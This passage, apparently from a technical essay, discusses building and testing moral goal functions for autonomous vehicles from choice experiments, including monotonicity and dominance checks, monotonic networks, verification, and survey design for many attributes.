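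Even with such a limit, the learned component could correct some serious mistakes. In the Moral Machine dilemma with the pregnant woman and the cat, Peterson, Agrawal and Griffiths' choice model predicted that 41 percent would save the woman, a log-odds gap of only 0.36 in the wrong direction. A capped correction could be just enough to reverse that. A larger mistake, such as a strong preference for staying out of a bus lane over saving a life, might need a bigger correction than the cap allows.

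When the learned component changes decisions about deaths and people agree with the changes, the readable formula is missing something. The developer can identify what those cases have in common and add it to the formula, as Agrawal and colleagues did. The engineer can check the new weight directly, and the vehicle may no longer need the learned component.

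## Checking monotonicity, dominance and extrapolation

A goal function can predict most choices correctly and still score an outcome higher because someone is hurt more severely. Three checks can reveal such faults before deployment, whether the score comes from a choice model's weights, a neural network or both.

A function is monotone if making an attribute worse, all else equal, never raises the score. A stricter version requires the score to fall. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one, and the dominated outcome should never score higher. Extrapolation means using a function on situations outside the range it was fitted to. Checking it means finding where that range ends and what the function does beyond it.

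If the function scores each outcome separately, the monotonicity and dominance checks are equivalent. You can turn any outcome into one it dominates by worsening one attribute at a time, and if no single step raises the score, the whole sequence can't either. A network that takes both outcomes as input at once can pass the monotonicity check and fail the dominance check. If it is slightly biased towards whichever option comes first, it may choose a dominated option in that position.

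| Check | Choice model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Sort each attribute's weights by severity and look for reversals. If there are interactions, repeat this for every level of the other attribute. | Worsen one attribute at a time in many outcomes and count how often the score rises. Alternatively, build the property into the network or prove it. |
| Dominance | Ordered weights guarantee it if there are no interactions. Otherwise, score dominated pairs. | Score dominated pairs, in both orders if the network reads the two outcomes together. |
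| Extrapolation | List the levels and combinations that no respondent saw, and collect new choices on the important ones. | Do the same, and also retrain without the most extreme cases and test on them. |

### Why ordered weights are enough in an additive model

Let w_i(k) be the weight on level k of attribute i. If outcome a dominates outcome b, then

V(a) − V(b) = Σ_i [w_i(a_i) − w_i(b_i)]

Each level a_i is at least as good as b_i and the weights are in order, so no bracket is negative and V(a) ≥ V(b).

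For six attributes with four levels each, an engineer therefore needs only 18 comparisons, three per attribute, to cover every pair of outcomes.

An interaction can break this guarantee. Suppose that a red light has a weight of −1 and a lasting trauma a weight of −2, and that respondents care less about traffic rules once someone is badly harmed. The analyst adds an interaction term, estimated at +1.5 (an invented number). A trauma alone then scores −2, while a trauma plus a red light scores −1 − 2 + 1.5 = −1.5. The vehicle would therefore choose a trauma with a red light violation over the same trauma without one, although both main weights have the right sign. An interaction of up to +1 would not have reversed the ranking. The engineer therefore has to calculate the effect of the red light both with and without the trauma.

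Some choice models allow interactions and rule out this fault. *A Multinomial Probit Model with Choquet Integral and Attribute Cut-offs* (Dubey, Cats and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula that weights groups of attributes as well as single ones. The score stays monotone as long as adding an attribute to a group never lowers the group's weight. Six attributes form 63 groups, though, so there are many more weights to read.

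### The published weights fail the check

Gros and colleagues let the software estimate each level freely, so nothing forced the weights into order. Of the 14 steps from one level to the next in their critical model, four go the wrong way, as do two of the 16 in the non-critical model:

| Model | Step that should lower the score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Briefly entering a bus lane (−1.71) to speeding (−1.24) | +0.47 |
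| Critical | Harming a young adult (−1.77) to harming a child (−1.30) | +0.47 |
| Critical | Harming someone on a crosswalk (−1.89) to someone who was pushed (−1.47) | +0.42 |
| Critical | Minimal (0.00) to low environmental damage (+0.49) | +0.49 |
| Non-critical | Harming someone of 80 or older (−0.48) to someone of 50 to 70 (−0.29) | +0.19 |
| Non-critical | Minimal (−0.34) to low environmental damage (−0.32) | +0.02 |

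(The order follows the numbering of the levels in the survey. A person on a crosswalk and a person who was pushed both seem blameless, so that reversal is debatable.)

These reversals can add up. Suppose two manoeuvres cause the same severe injury to the same person. The first briefly enters a bus lane and causes minimal environmental damage, while the second involves speeding through a residential area and causes low environmental damage. The first dominates the second, but the model scores the second 0.96 higher. It predicts that 72 percent of people would choose the second, and the vehicle would choose it every time. The survey used a dominance task to screen out careless respondents, and the fitted model should have been checked the same way.

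The data leave it uncertain whether the respondents really prefer speeding to using the bus lane. The two weights differ by 0.47, and their standard errors are 0.38 and 0.32. If the errors were unrelated, the difference would have a standard error of 0.50 and could easily be noise. But the estimates for the three kinds of violation are positively correlated, which makes the difference more precise. It would be statistically significant if the correlation between these two estimates were above about 0.78. The data firmly support a greater penalty for running a red light (a severe violation) than for speeding (a moderate one), because those weights differ by 0.63 and their reported correlation of 0.93 gives that difference a standard error of only 0.12.

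The comparison between the young adult and the child is easier to judge. The standard errors are 0.63 and 0.66 and the correlation is 0.82, so the gap of 0.47 has a standard error of 0.39. Its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.29 to 1.23, which includes values consistent with the expected order. With only 12 critical tasks, such reversals probably reflect which levels happened to appear together more than what people value.

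However, the vehicle would maximise a goal function that uses the published estimates and ignores their confidence intervals. The simplified model might not help, because the reversal is larger if that model omits the penalty for speeding.

An analyst can enforce the expected order by estimating each step down the severity scale as −exp(θ), which is negative for any θ. If a reversed order would fit the data better, the step shrinks towards zero and the two levels get nearly the same weight. The drop in log-likelihood when the constraint is added shows how strongly the choices conflict with the expected order. If the drop is large, respondents may hold the unexpected view, and someone should ask them about it.

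So a readable model can fail these checks, but anyone can find the failures by reading down a column of numbers. A network trained on the same answers might have learned the same reversals, or others that appear only in certain combinations, and nobody could have found them by reading its internal weights. Passing the checks doesn't make the trade-offs right. This model would let someone die rather than enter a bus lane, which violates neither monotonicity nor dominance because both weights have the right sign and only their sizes are wrong.

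### Testing a learned model by changing its inputs

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice*, describe a simple test that requires no access to a model's internals. For a goal function it would work as follows:

1. Take an outcome and record its score.
2. Make one attribute worse and leave the others alone.
3. Run the whole model again and check that the score has not risen.
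4. Repeat for other outcomes and attributes, and report the share of correct responses.

The third step has to include every learned part. TabFM-Logit always passes when the foundation model's predictions stay fixed, but it can fail when the model recalculates them, as it would in a vehicle.

The size of the change also matters. Wang and colleagues raise a price by 1 percent of its observed range, which suits a continuous attribute. When they later tried this on yes-or-no features, the change was too small to register in the computer's arithmetic, and they had to switch the features on or off instead. Most moral attributes come in levels, so the tester should change each one by a full level.

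With few attributes, a tester can check every case. A six-attribute function with 4,096 outcomes has only 18,432 single steps between them, and if the network scores each outcome separately, checking those steps also covers all 995,904 dominated pairs. With around twenty attributes, the tester has to sample.

#### What a clean sample shows

Suppose that 3,000 random tests turn up no failure. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)^3000. That chance is 5 percent when p is 0.001, so the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. (In general, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.)

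A fleet that makes 10 million such decisions a year could still make 10,000 bad ones with a failure rate of 0.1 percent. The bound also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose one case in 100,000 involves a child who was pushed into the road and a vehicle that can avoid the child only by running a red light. The chance that 3,000 random tests include such a case is only 3 percent, so the model could fail in every one of these cases and still pass.

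A tester can improve on this by sampling separately from each dangerous region, for example by running 3,000 tests on cases involving children. Software can also search for failures by starting from an ordinary case and adjusting its attributes to move the model closer to a wrong response.

#### Audits of foundation models

A less careful search was enough for the models that Wang and colleagues audited in May 2026. The audit tested whether raising the price of an option lowered the predicted probability of choosing it. *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* extended the audit to more data in June. In the table, the first number is the percentage of choices predicted correctly and the second is the percentage of cases in which the price rise lowered the predicted probability.

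| Model | Swissmetro | London trips | Wearable devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 63.6 / 100 | 70.8 / 100 | 62.8 / 100 |
| Mitra | 77.7 / 90.3 | 74.2 / 50.8 | 67.1 / 45.6 |
| TabPFN | 76.2 / 96.4 | – | 67.0 / 40.8 |
| Monotonic network | 63.1 / 100 | 52.6 / 100 | 64.0 / 100 |

(Mitra's first two price responses come from the May audit, which used a subsample of the London trips. On Swissmetro and in London, the test set included other choices by people in the training data.)

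On the wearables data, TabPFN responded correctly in only 40.8 percent of cases, even though it predicted choices better than the logit model. Five random tests would have had a 99 percent chance of finding at least one incorrect response.

The errors did not cancel out across people. The June audit also raised the price of one option at a time by 10 percent and added up everyone's predicted demand for it. In 4 of 14 scenarios, the raw foundation model predicted that demand for the option would rise. In the worst one, TabPFN predicted that the more expensive device would gain 4.4 percentage points of market share, while the logit predicted a loss of 4.8.

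Wang and colleagues attribute the London result to correlation. Wealthier people may take more expensive trips and also have strong preferences about how to travel, so a model can learn to associate high prices with being chosen. The pneumonia model learned to associate asthma with survival in the same way. This explanation fits the wearables survey less well, because its designers set the prices instead of observing them. A controlled choice experiment therefore may not prevent the same fault in a moral goal function, so a developer should run the test on harm, distress and every other attribute whose direction of effect is agreed.

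A model can also take too much computation to test thoroughly, which is a reason not to use it as a goal function. The May audit skipped TabPFN because the model had to process all the past choices again for every altered input. The June audit was able to test it on the two smaller datasets.

### Building monotonicity into a network

Developers can discourage wrong responses during training or make them impossible. In *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024) discouraged them. They trained networks on travel surveys from Chicago and London and added a penalty to the loss whenever a trip's predicted probability of, say, driving rose with the cost of driving.

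With 10,000 trips from Chicago, 7,000 of them used for training, the ordinary network responded correctly to cost in 88.8 percent of test cases and the penalised one in 99.0 percent. With 1,000 trips, the penalty raised the figure from 66.4 to 98.5 percent. The log-likelihood on new trips improved slightly in both cases, although very strong penalties made predictions worse. Building in a fact that everyone accepts, such as that people dislike paying more, can therefore partly make up for missing data. This is encouraging for moral surveys, which are usually small.

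Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that a penalty does not guarantee monotonicity, because it usually applies only to cases in the training data and the network may still violate monotonicity elsewhere. They take the second approach, which makes the network monotone by construction. If every connection has a non-negative weight and every hidden unit's output rises with its input, raising any input can only raise the score. A developer would enter harm with a minus sign, so that more harm lowers the score.

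The simplest version of this design, with non-negative weights and the common ReLU units, is seriously limited because it can represent only convex functions, which curve upwards. Since the curvature can go only one way, such a network is less free than an ordinary one to represent the first injury as mattering more, or less, than the second. Sartor and colleagues prove that a network with four layers can approximate any monotone function if its units level off on alternating sides. Their design allows connections of either sign but reverses the input of each unit that feeds a negative connection, so the two reversals cancel out.

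#### What it costs in accuracy

In the table above, the monotonic network was about as accurate as the logit on two datasets and 18 points less accurate in London. According to the June audit, it had non-negative weights and ReLU units, the combination Sartor and colleagues found so restrictive, so a better design might have done much better. Their own network matched or beat other monotone methods on five datasets, scoring 69.5 percent on the COMPAS data where the others scored between 67.8 and 69.3. But they did not include an unconstrained network, so their comparison can't show how much monotonicity itself reduces accuracy.

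Feng and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. They trained TasteNet, in which a network sets the readable weights, both with and without a constraint on the sign of those weights. On the larger samples, the constrained version's accuracy was 0.4 percentage points higher in both cities, and its log-likelihood was slightly worse. The sign constraint therefore seems to have little effect on predictive performance, and the large losses probably come from restrictive designs. A monotonic network still has no single trade-off ratio for the public to read.

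#### When a constraint deletes an attribute

A function that ignores harm passes the basic monotonicity check, since its score never rises with harm. This can happen in practice because one common constraint replaces any weight of the wrong sign with zero. Salvadé and Hillel (2025) used this constraint in *Functional effects models* and found that it pushed some learned weights towards zero for most people. In Feng and colleagues' larger Chicago sample, a TasteNet with this constraint never responded to cost in the wrong direction, but higher cost clearly lowered predicted demand in only 42.6 percent of cases. A version that used an exponential to keep the weights negative reached 99.9 percent.

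A manufacturer could therefore truthfully certify that its vehicle never prefers more distress to less, even if distress has no effect on the vehicle's choices. The report on a monotonicity check should also state how often the score fell.

### Proving that no failure exists

Formal verification tries to prove that a network has a property, rather than testing it on a sample of inputs. An engineer writes the network and the property as a set of mathematical constraints, and a solver looks for a counterexample. For dominance, a counterexample is a pair of outcomes a and b where b is no better than a on any attribute but has a higher score. If the solver shows that no such pair exists, the network satisfies dominance for every possible input. *When to Trust AI* (2023) calls these methods complete if they encode the network exactly, because they then always end in either a proof or a real counterexample,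 given enough time.

A network of ReLU units can be encoded exactly, using one yes-or-no variable per unit to record whether it is on or off (outputting zero). Everything else is linear. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) uses this encoding, known as mixed integer linear programming, to verify monotonicity or find violations. The number of on-off patterns makes this difficult. A network with 96 hidden units has 2^96 of them, although solvers can rule out large groups at once.

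Checking monotonicity also requires the solver to compare two runs of the same network, whereas a simpler safety property, such as a limit on the output, involves only one. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) develops a method for properties of this kind, though it tests the method on robustness, the property that small changes in the input don't change the output much. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), checking the monotonicity of a trained network is exactly as hard as certifying its robustness, so the same solvers can do both. Networks with smooth sigmoid units are harder to check, so existing tools either handle only piecewise linear networks or don't guarantee a definite answer.

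A developer who expects to verify a goal function should choose ReLU units and keep the network small. *SMiLE* (2025), which trains networks that provably have such properties for every input, used layers of 8 to 64 units in its monotonicity experiment. Agrawal and colleagues' Moral Machine network is similar in size, with three layers of 32 units. A foundation model is much harder to verify because its predictions also depend on the whole table of past choices it takes as input.

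Verification can cover any requirement that an engineer can state precisely, such as never accepting a death to avoid breaking a traffic rule. If a computer can score every outcome, doing so proves whether the requirement holds, and no solver is needed.

### Beyond the data

A linear weight makes extrapolation easy to predict. Suppose a model fitted to speeds of 10 to 20 km/h over the limit gives a penalty of 0.05 per km/h (an invented number). At 80 km/h over the limit, the penalty would be 4, which anyone can calculate before a vehicle is in that situation. But no respondent judged such a case, and many people would consider it far more than four times as bad as driving 20 km/h over the limit.

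Feng and colleagues tested travel models outside their training range by sorting 10,000 trips by driving cost, training on the cheaper 80 percent and testing on the rest. In Chicago, the ordinary network's share of correct responses to cost fell from 88.8 percent on a random test set to 31.7 percent on the costlier trips. In London, its share for public transport fares was 18.5 percent. The logit's share stayed at 98 percent in both cities.

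However, the logit predicted the expensive trips poorly. In Chicago, it gave the observed choices a geometric mean probability of 36 percent, barely better than the 33 percent from guessing among three options and well below its 49 percent on the random test set. The network reached 51 percent on the expensive trips, despite usually getting the direction wrong (all four figures follow from the published log-likelihoods and the number of options). The network was therefore more informative than the consistent, readable logit, but advice based on it about raising prices would have been absurd. The best of the penalised networks predicted better than both, at 56 percent, and responded correctly in 92.3 percent of cases, though about one response in 13 was still wrong.

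Networks can also fail by flattening out. Sartor and colleagues note that a monotonic network built from units with a maximum output also has a maximum output, so it can't continue a trend beyond the data. In a goal function, additional victims would then hardly count above a certain number.

Most extrapolation in a choice experiment is to new combinations of attribute levels, not to extreme values. In Gros and colleagues' 30 tasks, respondents saw at most 60 of the 3,072 outcomes that the levels allow, or 2 percent. The model scores the other 98 percent by assuming that the attributes' effects are additive. Respondents said that responsibility matters less when the person at risk is a child, so this assumption will fail for some of these outcomes. A vehicle can at least record the combinations it scores that no respondent saw, so that the developer can include the frequent ones in the next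 survey.

### The harm rule that no choice tested

The largest extrapolation in the vehicle study comes from the fixed rule applied before the weights. If one outcome involves at most a minor injury and the other a severe injury or a death, the vehicle chooses the first, whatever the other attributes are. No task paired outcomes from these two severity groups, so the 2,088 answers contain no information about this rule. The most important trade-off in the function is therefore based on a pilot with ten people.

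The rule is plausible in most cases. All the respondents said that a vehicle should always consider physical harm, and few people would accept a disability to avoid a red light. But a vehicle can always consider physical harm without always putting it first. When describing how they decided, some respondents said they would rather let someone of 80 or older die than leave a child with lifelong post-traumatic stress. If the child has only a minor physical injury, the rule saves the older person instead, because it ignores psychological harm when the physical harm falls in different groups.

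Another problem is that the rule only compares outcomes that are certain, while almost every manoeuvre carries some small risk of a severe injury. Suppose swerving will certainly cause a minor injury, while braking has a 1 percent chance of causing a severe one and will otherwise hurt nobody. The rule can't rank these options. The vehicle can't weight the scores by their probabilities either, because the two models have separate zero points and scales, and nothing in the data connects them. Gros and colleagues suggest classifying situations by thresholds for the probability and size of the harm, but acknowledge that there will be grey zones. Near a threshold, a tiny change in a sensor reading could switch the vehicle from one set of weights to the other.

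A few additional tasks could test the rule by asking respondents to choose between a severe injury and a minor one, with the minor-injury option worse in every other respect because it involves a child, a lasting trauma and a severe traffic violation. If all 87 respondents still chose the minor injury, the researchers could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 3.4 percent of similar people would disagree. If a substantial minority chose the severe injury, their answers would help put the two models on a common scale. Tasks that state probabilities, such as a 1 percent chance of a severe injury, would more closely match the decisions the vehicle has to make.

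### Attributes with no agreed direction

Requiring a function to be monotone in harm, so that more harm is always worse, is uncontroversial, but requiring it to be monotone in age is not. The survey's "fair innings" attribute is based on the assumption that harming a younger person is worse. Many respondents chose accordingly, but some doubted whether this was justified, and 12 percent said that a vehicle should never consider the attribute. Gros and colleagues also say that German law prohibits such preferences.

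The reversal between the young adult and the child is a fault only if the function is supposed to protect the younger person. A developer who corrects it by forcing the weights to fall with age has decided that children's lives count for more than young adults' and that the lives of people over 80 count for least. Setting all the age weights to zero is also a moral decision. So is leaving their order unconstrained, since the vehicle would then act on whatever preferences the survey found.

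The same choice affects the dominance check. If the order of ages is in dispute, two outcomes that harm people of different ages cannot be ranked by dominance, so the tester should compare only outcomes in which the victims' ages match. Lattice networks, which *RUMBoost* (2024) lists among the learned choice models, can also accommodate this dispute, because they can be monotone in some attributes and unconstrained in others.

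Choosing a required direction for responsibility needs similar care. Most people may agree that harming a blameless pedestrian is worse than harming one who ran into the road, but some respondents questioned whether being at fault should expose anyone to a more serious injury. Before anyone sees the estimated weights, the developer should record the required direction for each attribute, or that there is none, and who decided this. Otherwise, whether a surprising weight is called an error or a finding could easily depend on whether it is welcome.

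## Extending choice experiments to situations with many attributes

The six attributes in Gros and colleagues' goal function leave out a lot that matters in traffic, such as the number of people harmed. A function that covered everything their respondents asked for could easily need twenty attributes. With four levels each, the problem grows like this:

| | Six attributes | Twenty attributes |
|---|---|---|
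| Possible outcomes | 4,096 | 1.1 trillion |
| Possible pairs of outcomes | 8.4 million | 6 × 10²³ |
| Parameters for single attributes (main effects) | 18 | 60 |
| Parameters for two-way interactions | 135 | 1,710 |
| People needed for main effects | 23 | 75 |
| People needed for main effects and all two-way interactions | 192 | 2,213 |

(The last two rows apply the rule of 30 choices per parameter and assume that each person answers 24 tasks.)

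The number of possible outcomes grows rapidly with the number of attributes, but an analyst can fit a weighted sum by estimating only three gaps per attribute, so going from six attributes to twenty only triples the sample. Interactions make the survey expensive, and estimating all of them would also take at least 1,770 different tasks, one for each parameter. An analyst can avoid most of this expense by choosing in advance which interactions to estimate. For example, letting the victim's age affect the weights of the other 19 attributes adds 171 parameters and brings the sample to 289 people.

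These are minimum numbers for one set of weights. Practitioner guidance cited in *AllotNet* also recommends around 200 respondents in every subgroup to be studied separately. Recruiting a few hundred people is not hard, but getting any of them to weigh twenty attributes at once is much harder.

### What long tasks do to the answers

A choice task with two options and six attributes has 12 entries to read, and one with twenty attributes has 40. Even with 12 entries, 12 percent of respondents in Gros and colleagues' study were not confident about their decisions. When asked what had guided them, respondents named physical harm most often, and legality and environmental harm less often.

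People who face a long task may still weigh every attribute but make more mistakes. All the weights then shrink by the same factor, so the trade-off ratios stay the same. More respondents can compensate for this, but if the weights halve, the survey needs about four times as many answers to estimate them with the same relative precision.

Skipping attributes does more damage. If half the respondents tire and stop reading before they reach legality, the estimated weight on legality falls by roughly half while the weight on physical harm stays the same, so the vehicle will run red lights more readily. With a larger sample, the analyst would only estimate the wrong ratio more precisely. The analyst also can't simply correct for skipping, because some people ignore legality on principle and their choices look the same as those of people who skipped it.

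A designer can measure how much extra attributes distort choices by randomly assigning participants to tasks with six, twelve or twenty attributes, with the same six in every version. The comparison should use trade-off ratios among those six, because a change in raw weights could reflect either noisier choices or ignored attributes. If the ratios change with the number of attributes, the designer should use fewer.

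### Cutting the list first

The simplest remedy is to screen the attributes first and run the choice experiment on those that remain. The relevance ratings that Gros and colleagues collected in their first study can be used for this screening. The researchers scored each attribute by its highest average in any scenario where it applied, rather than its overall average, because they wanted to know whether it was ever relevant. This is a sensible rule for a first screening. Participants split almost evenly on whether the original list was complete, and their proposals added energy efficiency and environmental harm. The researchers did not delete any attribute for a low score because they considered that a decision for the legislator.

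Screening by ratings may remove attributes that people call unimportant but that weigh heavily when they have to choose. In the vehicle study, participants rated the legality of the vehicle's action in life-or-death scenarios at only 2.42 out of 5, so a cut-off of 3 would have removed it. Yet in the later choice experiment, the critical model's penalty for running a red light was 1.87, compared with 1.15 for the step from a severe injury to a death. These weights are uncertain because there were too few critical tasks, but screening by ratings would have prevented the study from finding the conflict between ratings and choices.

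A small pilot with real choices is a better way to screen attributes. The analyst drops an attribute if moving from its best level to its worst barely changes the score. This can still remove an attribute that matters a great deal in only a few cases, such as a pedestrian's vulnerability, so the analyst should publish the deleted attributes too.

### Showing a few attributes at a time

A partial-profile design keeps all twenty attributes but shows only some of them, say five, in each task. Researchers tell respondents to treat the two options as identical in every other respect. The set of attributes shown changes from task to task, and over the whole survey each attribute appears alongside many others. The analyst then fits one model to all the answers.

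This works if the score is a weighted sum, since attributes on which the options are equal cancel out. It also requires respondents to believe the instruction. In Gros and colleagues' pilot, people found it incoherent for someone to die without distressing anyone. If a task mentions a death but omits psychological harm, such people may well assume the distress anyway. The weight on death would then include some of the weight on distress, and a vehicle that scored both would count the distress twice.

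Each choice between partial profiles also provides data on fewer attributes. *AllotNet* recommends at least 500 appearances of each attribute level. When every task shows every attribute, a four-level attribute reaches that number after about 1,000 choices, however many attributes there are. When each task shows five of twenty attributes, it takes 4,000 choices, or 167 people. Interactions require far more data, because two given attributes appear together in only one task out of 19. Getting 500 appearances of each combination of their levels would take about 76,000 choices, compared with 4,000 if every task showed every attribute. Partial profiles therefore make it feasible to estimate a weighted sum of many attributes, but testing whether a weighted sum is the right model takes many more choices.

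#### Linking separate experiments

A designer can instead split the list into several experiments that share one attribute. For example, four groups of people might each see physical harm plus four or five of the other 19 attributes. The shared attribute gives the experiments a common unit. Dividing every weight by the gap between the physical harm weights from the same experiment removes differences in how consistently the groups answered.

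Suppose that the step from a minor to a severe injury has a weight of 2.0 in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second (all these numbers are invented). Running a red light has a weight of 1.0 in the first, and hitting a wheelchair user rather than someone who could jump clear has a weight of 0.8 in the second. By raw weight, running the red light is worse. Dividing each weight by the injury weight from the same experiment reverses the order, giving 0.5 for the red light and 0.8 for the wheelchair user's vulnerability.

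The method assumes that physical harm means the same thing in every experiment, and any error in the harm gap carries over to every weight measured against it. If the harm gap has a relative error of 15 percent and another weight has one of 20 percent, their ratio has an error of about 25 percent. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs, and in this design the attributes in 135 of those pairs never appear together in a task, so the experiments can't test whether those attributes interact.

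Grouping related attributes reduces that risk. Gros and colleagues' classification places detailed attributes under harm, fairness and cost. People could trade off these broad categories in one experiment, while smaller experiments established how, for instance, the type and duration of an injury combine to determine the level of harm. The designer would then have to check that "severe harm" means the same thing in the broad experiment as in the detailed one.

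Without any link, the designer ends up with weights on unconnected scales, as in Gros and colleagues' critical and non-critical models.

### Choosing each question from the earlier answers

Most fixed surveys include questions that reveal little. If someone has just accepted five red lights to prevent a trauma, asking whether they would accept one will probably add nothing. In adaptive questioning, which computer scientists call active learning, the software refits its model after every answer and looks for the most informative pair of options to present next.

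If a person's trade-off between red lights and traumas lies in one of 16 possible ranges, asking each time about the midpoint of the remaining ranges finds the right one in four questions, while working upwards from the bottom could take 15. But a careless mistake on the first question confines the other three to the wrong half. Practical methods allow for some error, though they remain sensitive to assumptions about its form.

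Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested two such methods on simulated people. One picks the pair closest to the current model's dividing line between choosing A and choosing B. The other is Bayesian. It keeps track of many possible utility functions and asks about a pair on which they disagree. The baseline picked pairs at random. The simulated people violated the methods' assumptions in three ways that research on moral psychology makes plausible:

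- *Their preferences changed during the survey.* Some simplified their rule after a few questions, some made it more complicated, and some replaced it. With few features, the Bayesian method recovered and soon overtook random questions. With many features and a drastic change, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions, or did worse, because they had chosen their questions to suit the old preferences.
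- *They used a different kind of rule from the model.* When someone decided by a small decision tree and the software fitted a weighted sum, clever questions could at best find the best weighted sum, which still predicted badly. Where the mismatch was large, adaptive and random questions performed about equally.
- *They answered inconsistently.* The Bayesian method still beat random questions when people wavered only over close calls. When the weights themselves varied from one answer to the next, adaptive questioning helped only if the variation was small.

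The first result is a problem here because the long list of attributes is the reason for wanting adaptive questions. People who have never thought about environmental damage in a crash may well form their views on it during the survey. Simulations can't show how often real respondents' views change that drastically.

A goal function requires only one set of weights for a population, so the designer can adapt the questions between waves of respondents instead of within each person's session. For example, the first 100 people could answer a fixed set of questions, and the designer could use the weights estimated from their answers to choose the next set. This keeps much of the benefit of adaptation with less risk, because nobody's early mistakes affect their own later questions. The designer should also include a few tasks that are the same for everyone and some random ones, since answers to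 questions selected to suit one model can be a poor test of another.

### Borrowing information from other respondents

If each person sees only a few attributes, nobody answers enough questions to reveal all of their own weights. Hierarchical Bayesian estimation fills the gaps with information from everyone else. It uses the mixed logit's assumption that people's weights vary around a population average, adds prior assumptions about that average and spread, and estimates both levels together. For a single weight, a good approximation is

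estimate = (b/s² + μ/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²)

where b is the value that fits the person's own answers best, s is its standard error, μ is the population average and τ is the spread between people. Suppose that someone's few answers about red lights suggest a weight of −3 with a standard error of 2, while the population average is −1 with a spread of 1. The estimate is −1.4. If the person had answered enough questions to reduce the standard error to 0.5, it would be −2.6.

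The approach suits small samples, but it has two weaknesses when there are many attributes. Describing how 60 weights vary and correlate across people takes 1,830 parameters, so the estimates depend heavily on the prior assumptions unless the sample is large. The method also pulls the estimates for unusual people towards the average. If a minority holds a firm and distinctive view about an attribute that each member saw only once or twice, the method will understate that view. A model with latent classes can reduce this effect if the minority is big enough to form a class.

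If no task showed two attributes together, pooling answers across respondents can't show how they interact, and the estimate of their interaction will match the prior.

### Using data that nobody designed

With millions of choices, an analyst might skip careful design. Because the Moral Machine dataset is so large, Agrawal and colleagues found interactions that a short survey would have missed. The attributes must still vary enough, and independently enough, for the model to separate their effects.

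Collecting more answers doesn't help when the description is ambiguous. Gros and colleagues point out that people might spare a child in the Moral Machine because the child seems more vulnerable and less able to get out of the way, or because the child has had less of a normal lifespan. The first reason would also favor sparing a frail person of 85, but the second would not, and more answers about "a child" can't show which reason people had. Records of real driving have a further problem, since they show what drivers did in a fraction of a second rather than what anybody thinks a vehicle should do.

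### From a real scene to attribute levels

Survey respondents read that a victim will suffer a severe injury and is partially responsible, but a vehicle receives camera images, distances and speeds. Another model has to turn these into attribute levels before the weights can be applied. Gros proposes such a hybrid system in a 2026 thesis, with learned networks processing the data and explicit moral attributes governing the decision. When respondents in the choice experiment asked for details such as the weather and the degree of uncertainty, Gros and colleagues replied that the vehicle would take these into account when it estimated the attributes. This is reasonable, but it makes the system depend heavily on a model that the survey did not test.

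The estimates will be probabilities. If p_ik is the probability that manoeuvre a leads to level k of attribute i, and w_ik is that level's weight, the manoeuvre's expected score is

E[V(a)] = Σ_i Σ_k p_ik w_ik

With the familiar weights, running a red light scores −1 and a lasting trauma scores −2. Swerving means running the light for certain and hurts nobody, so it scores −1. Braking is legal but has a 60 percent chance of traumatising a pedestrian, so it scores 0.6 × −2 = −1.2, and the vehicle should swerve. If the prediction model wrongly estimates the chance at 40 percent, braking appears to score −0.8, and the vehicle makes the wrong decision to brake even though every weight is right.

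The error in the score equals the weight multiplied by the error in the probability, here 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Outcomes with large weights therefore need more accurate predictions. For an outcome with a weight of −20, an error of just two percentage points also shifts the score by 0.4.

Replacing the probabilities with the most likely level would make things worse, because the vehicle would treat a 40 percent chance of a trauma as zero and would not commit even a trivial infraction to avoid it.

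Errors can also do harm when they average to zero. Suppose three manoeuvres are equally good, and each one's estimated score is independently 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low with equal probability. The vehicle picks the manoeuvre with the highest estimate. At least one estimate is too high seven times out of eight, so the selected manoeuvre's score is overestimated by 0.375 on average. The vehicle therefore favours manoeuvres whose harm it has underestimated, and this effect grows with the number of manoeuvres it considers.

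A plain weighted sum has the advantage that its expected score depends only on the separate probabilities for each attribute, which for twenty attributes means 60 independent numbers. Adding an interaction between trauma and legality requires their joint probabilities, and a neural network that can combine all twenty attributes may need a probability for each of the 1.1 trillion outcomes. In practice, the vehicle would simulate a sample of outcomes instead, and could miss rare and terrible ones.

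#### Attributes that no sensor measures

Engineers can compare predicted injuries with crash data, but there is no similar record of responsibility. People have to label who is responsible in each scene, and they may disagree about whether a distracted pedestrian on a faded crosswalk is partly to blame. The developer should report how often the labellers agree with each other, as well as how often the model's predictions match their labels.

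Gros and colleagues' function requires the vehicle to classify a situation as critical or non-critical before selecting a set of weights, but even this most basic distinction is hard to draw. In their study of drawings and animations, they defined a critical scenario as one with a high probability of harm and asked people to classify what they saw. For scenarios designed to be non-critical, only 60 percent of answers matched the researchers' classification with drawings, and 50 percent with animations. A classifier trained on such labels would reproduce these inconsistencies.

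*AllotNet* offers a rare measurement of how much the input data matter. Its encoder is a component that converts ordinary household records into the model's ethical criteria. Nowak applied it to four public household surveys and compared the resulting need scores with a standard measure of food consumption. The rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.80 on three of them. On the fourth, where every income figure was an estimate, it was 0.29. The readable weights were the same each time. (Food consumption is itself one of the encoder's inputs, and Nowak chose some settings after a first run on the same surveys, so even the higher figures flatter the encoder.)

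### Finding readable dimensions in text and images

The remedies so far start from a list of attributes that people wrote, but software can also propose the list. A language model can convert any text into an embedding, a long series of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A preference model can learn a weight for each number, but the individual numbers mean nothing to a reader.

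Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, look for directions in the embedding that do have a meaning. Their method has five steps:

1. Sample pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. Ask a language model for reasons to choose each option.
3. Have it condense the reasons into about ten named dimensions, such as privacy or social harmony.
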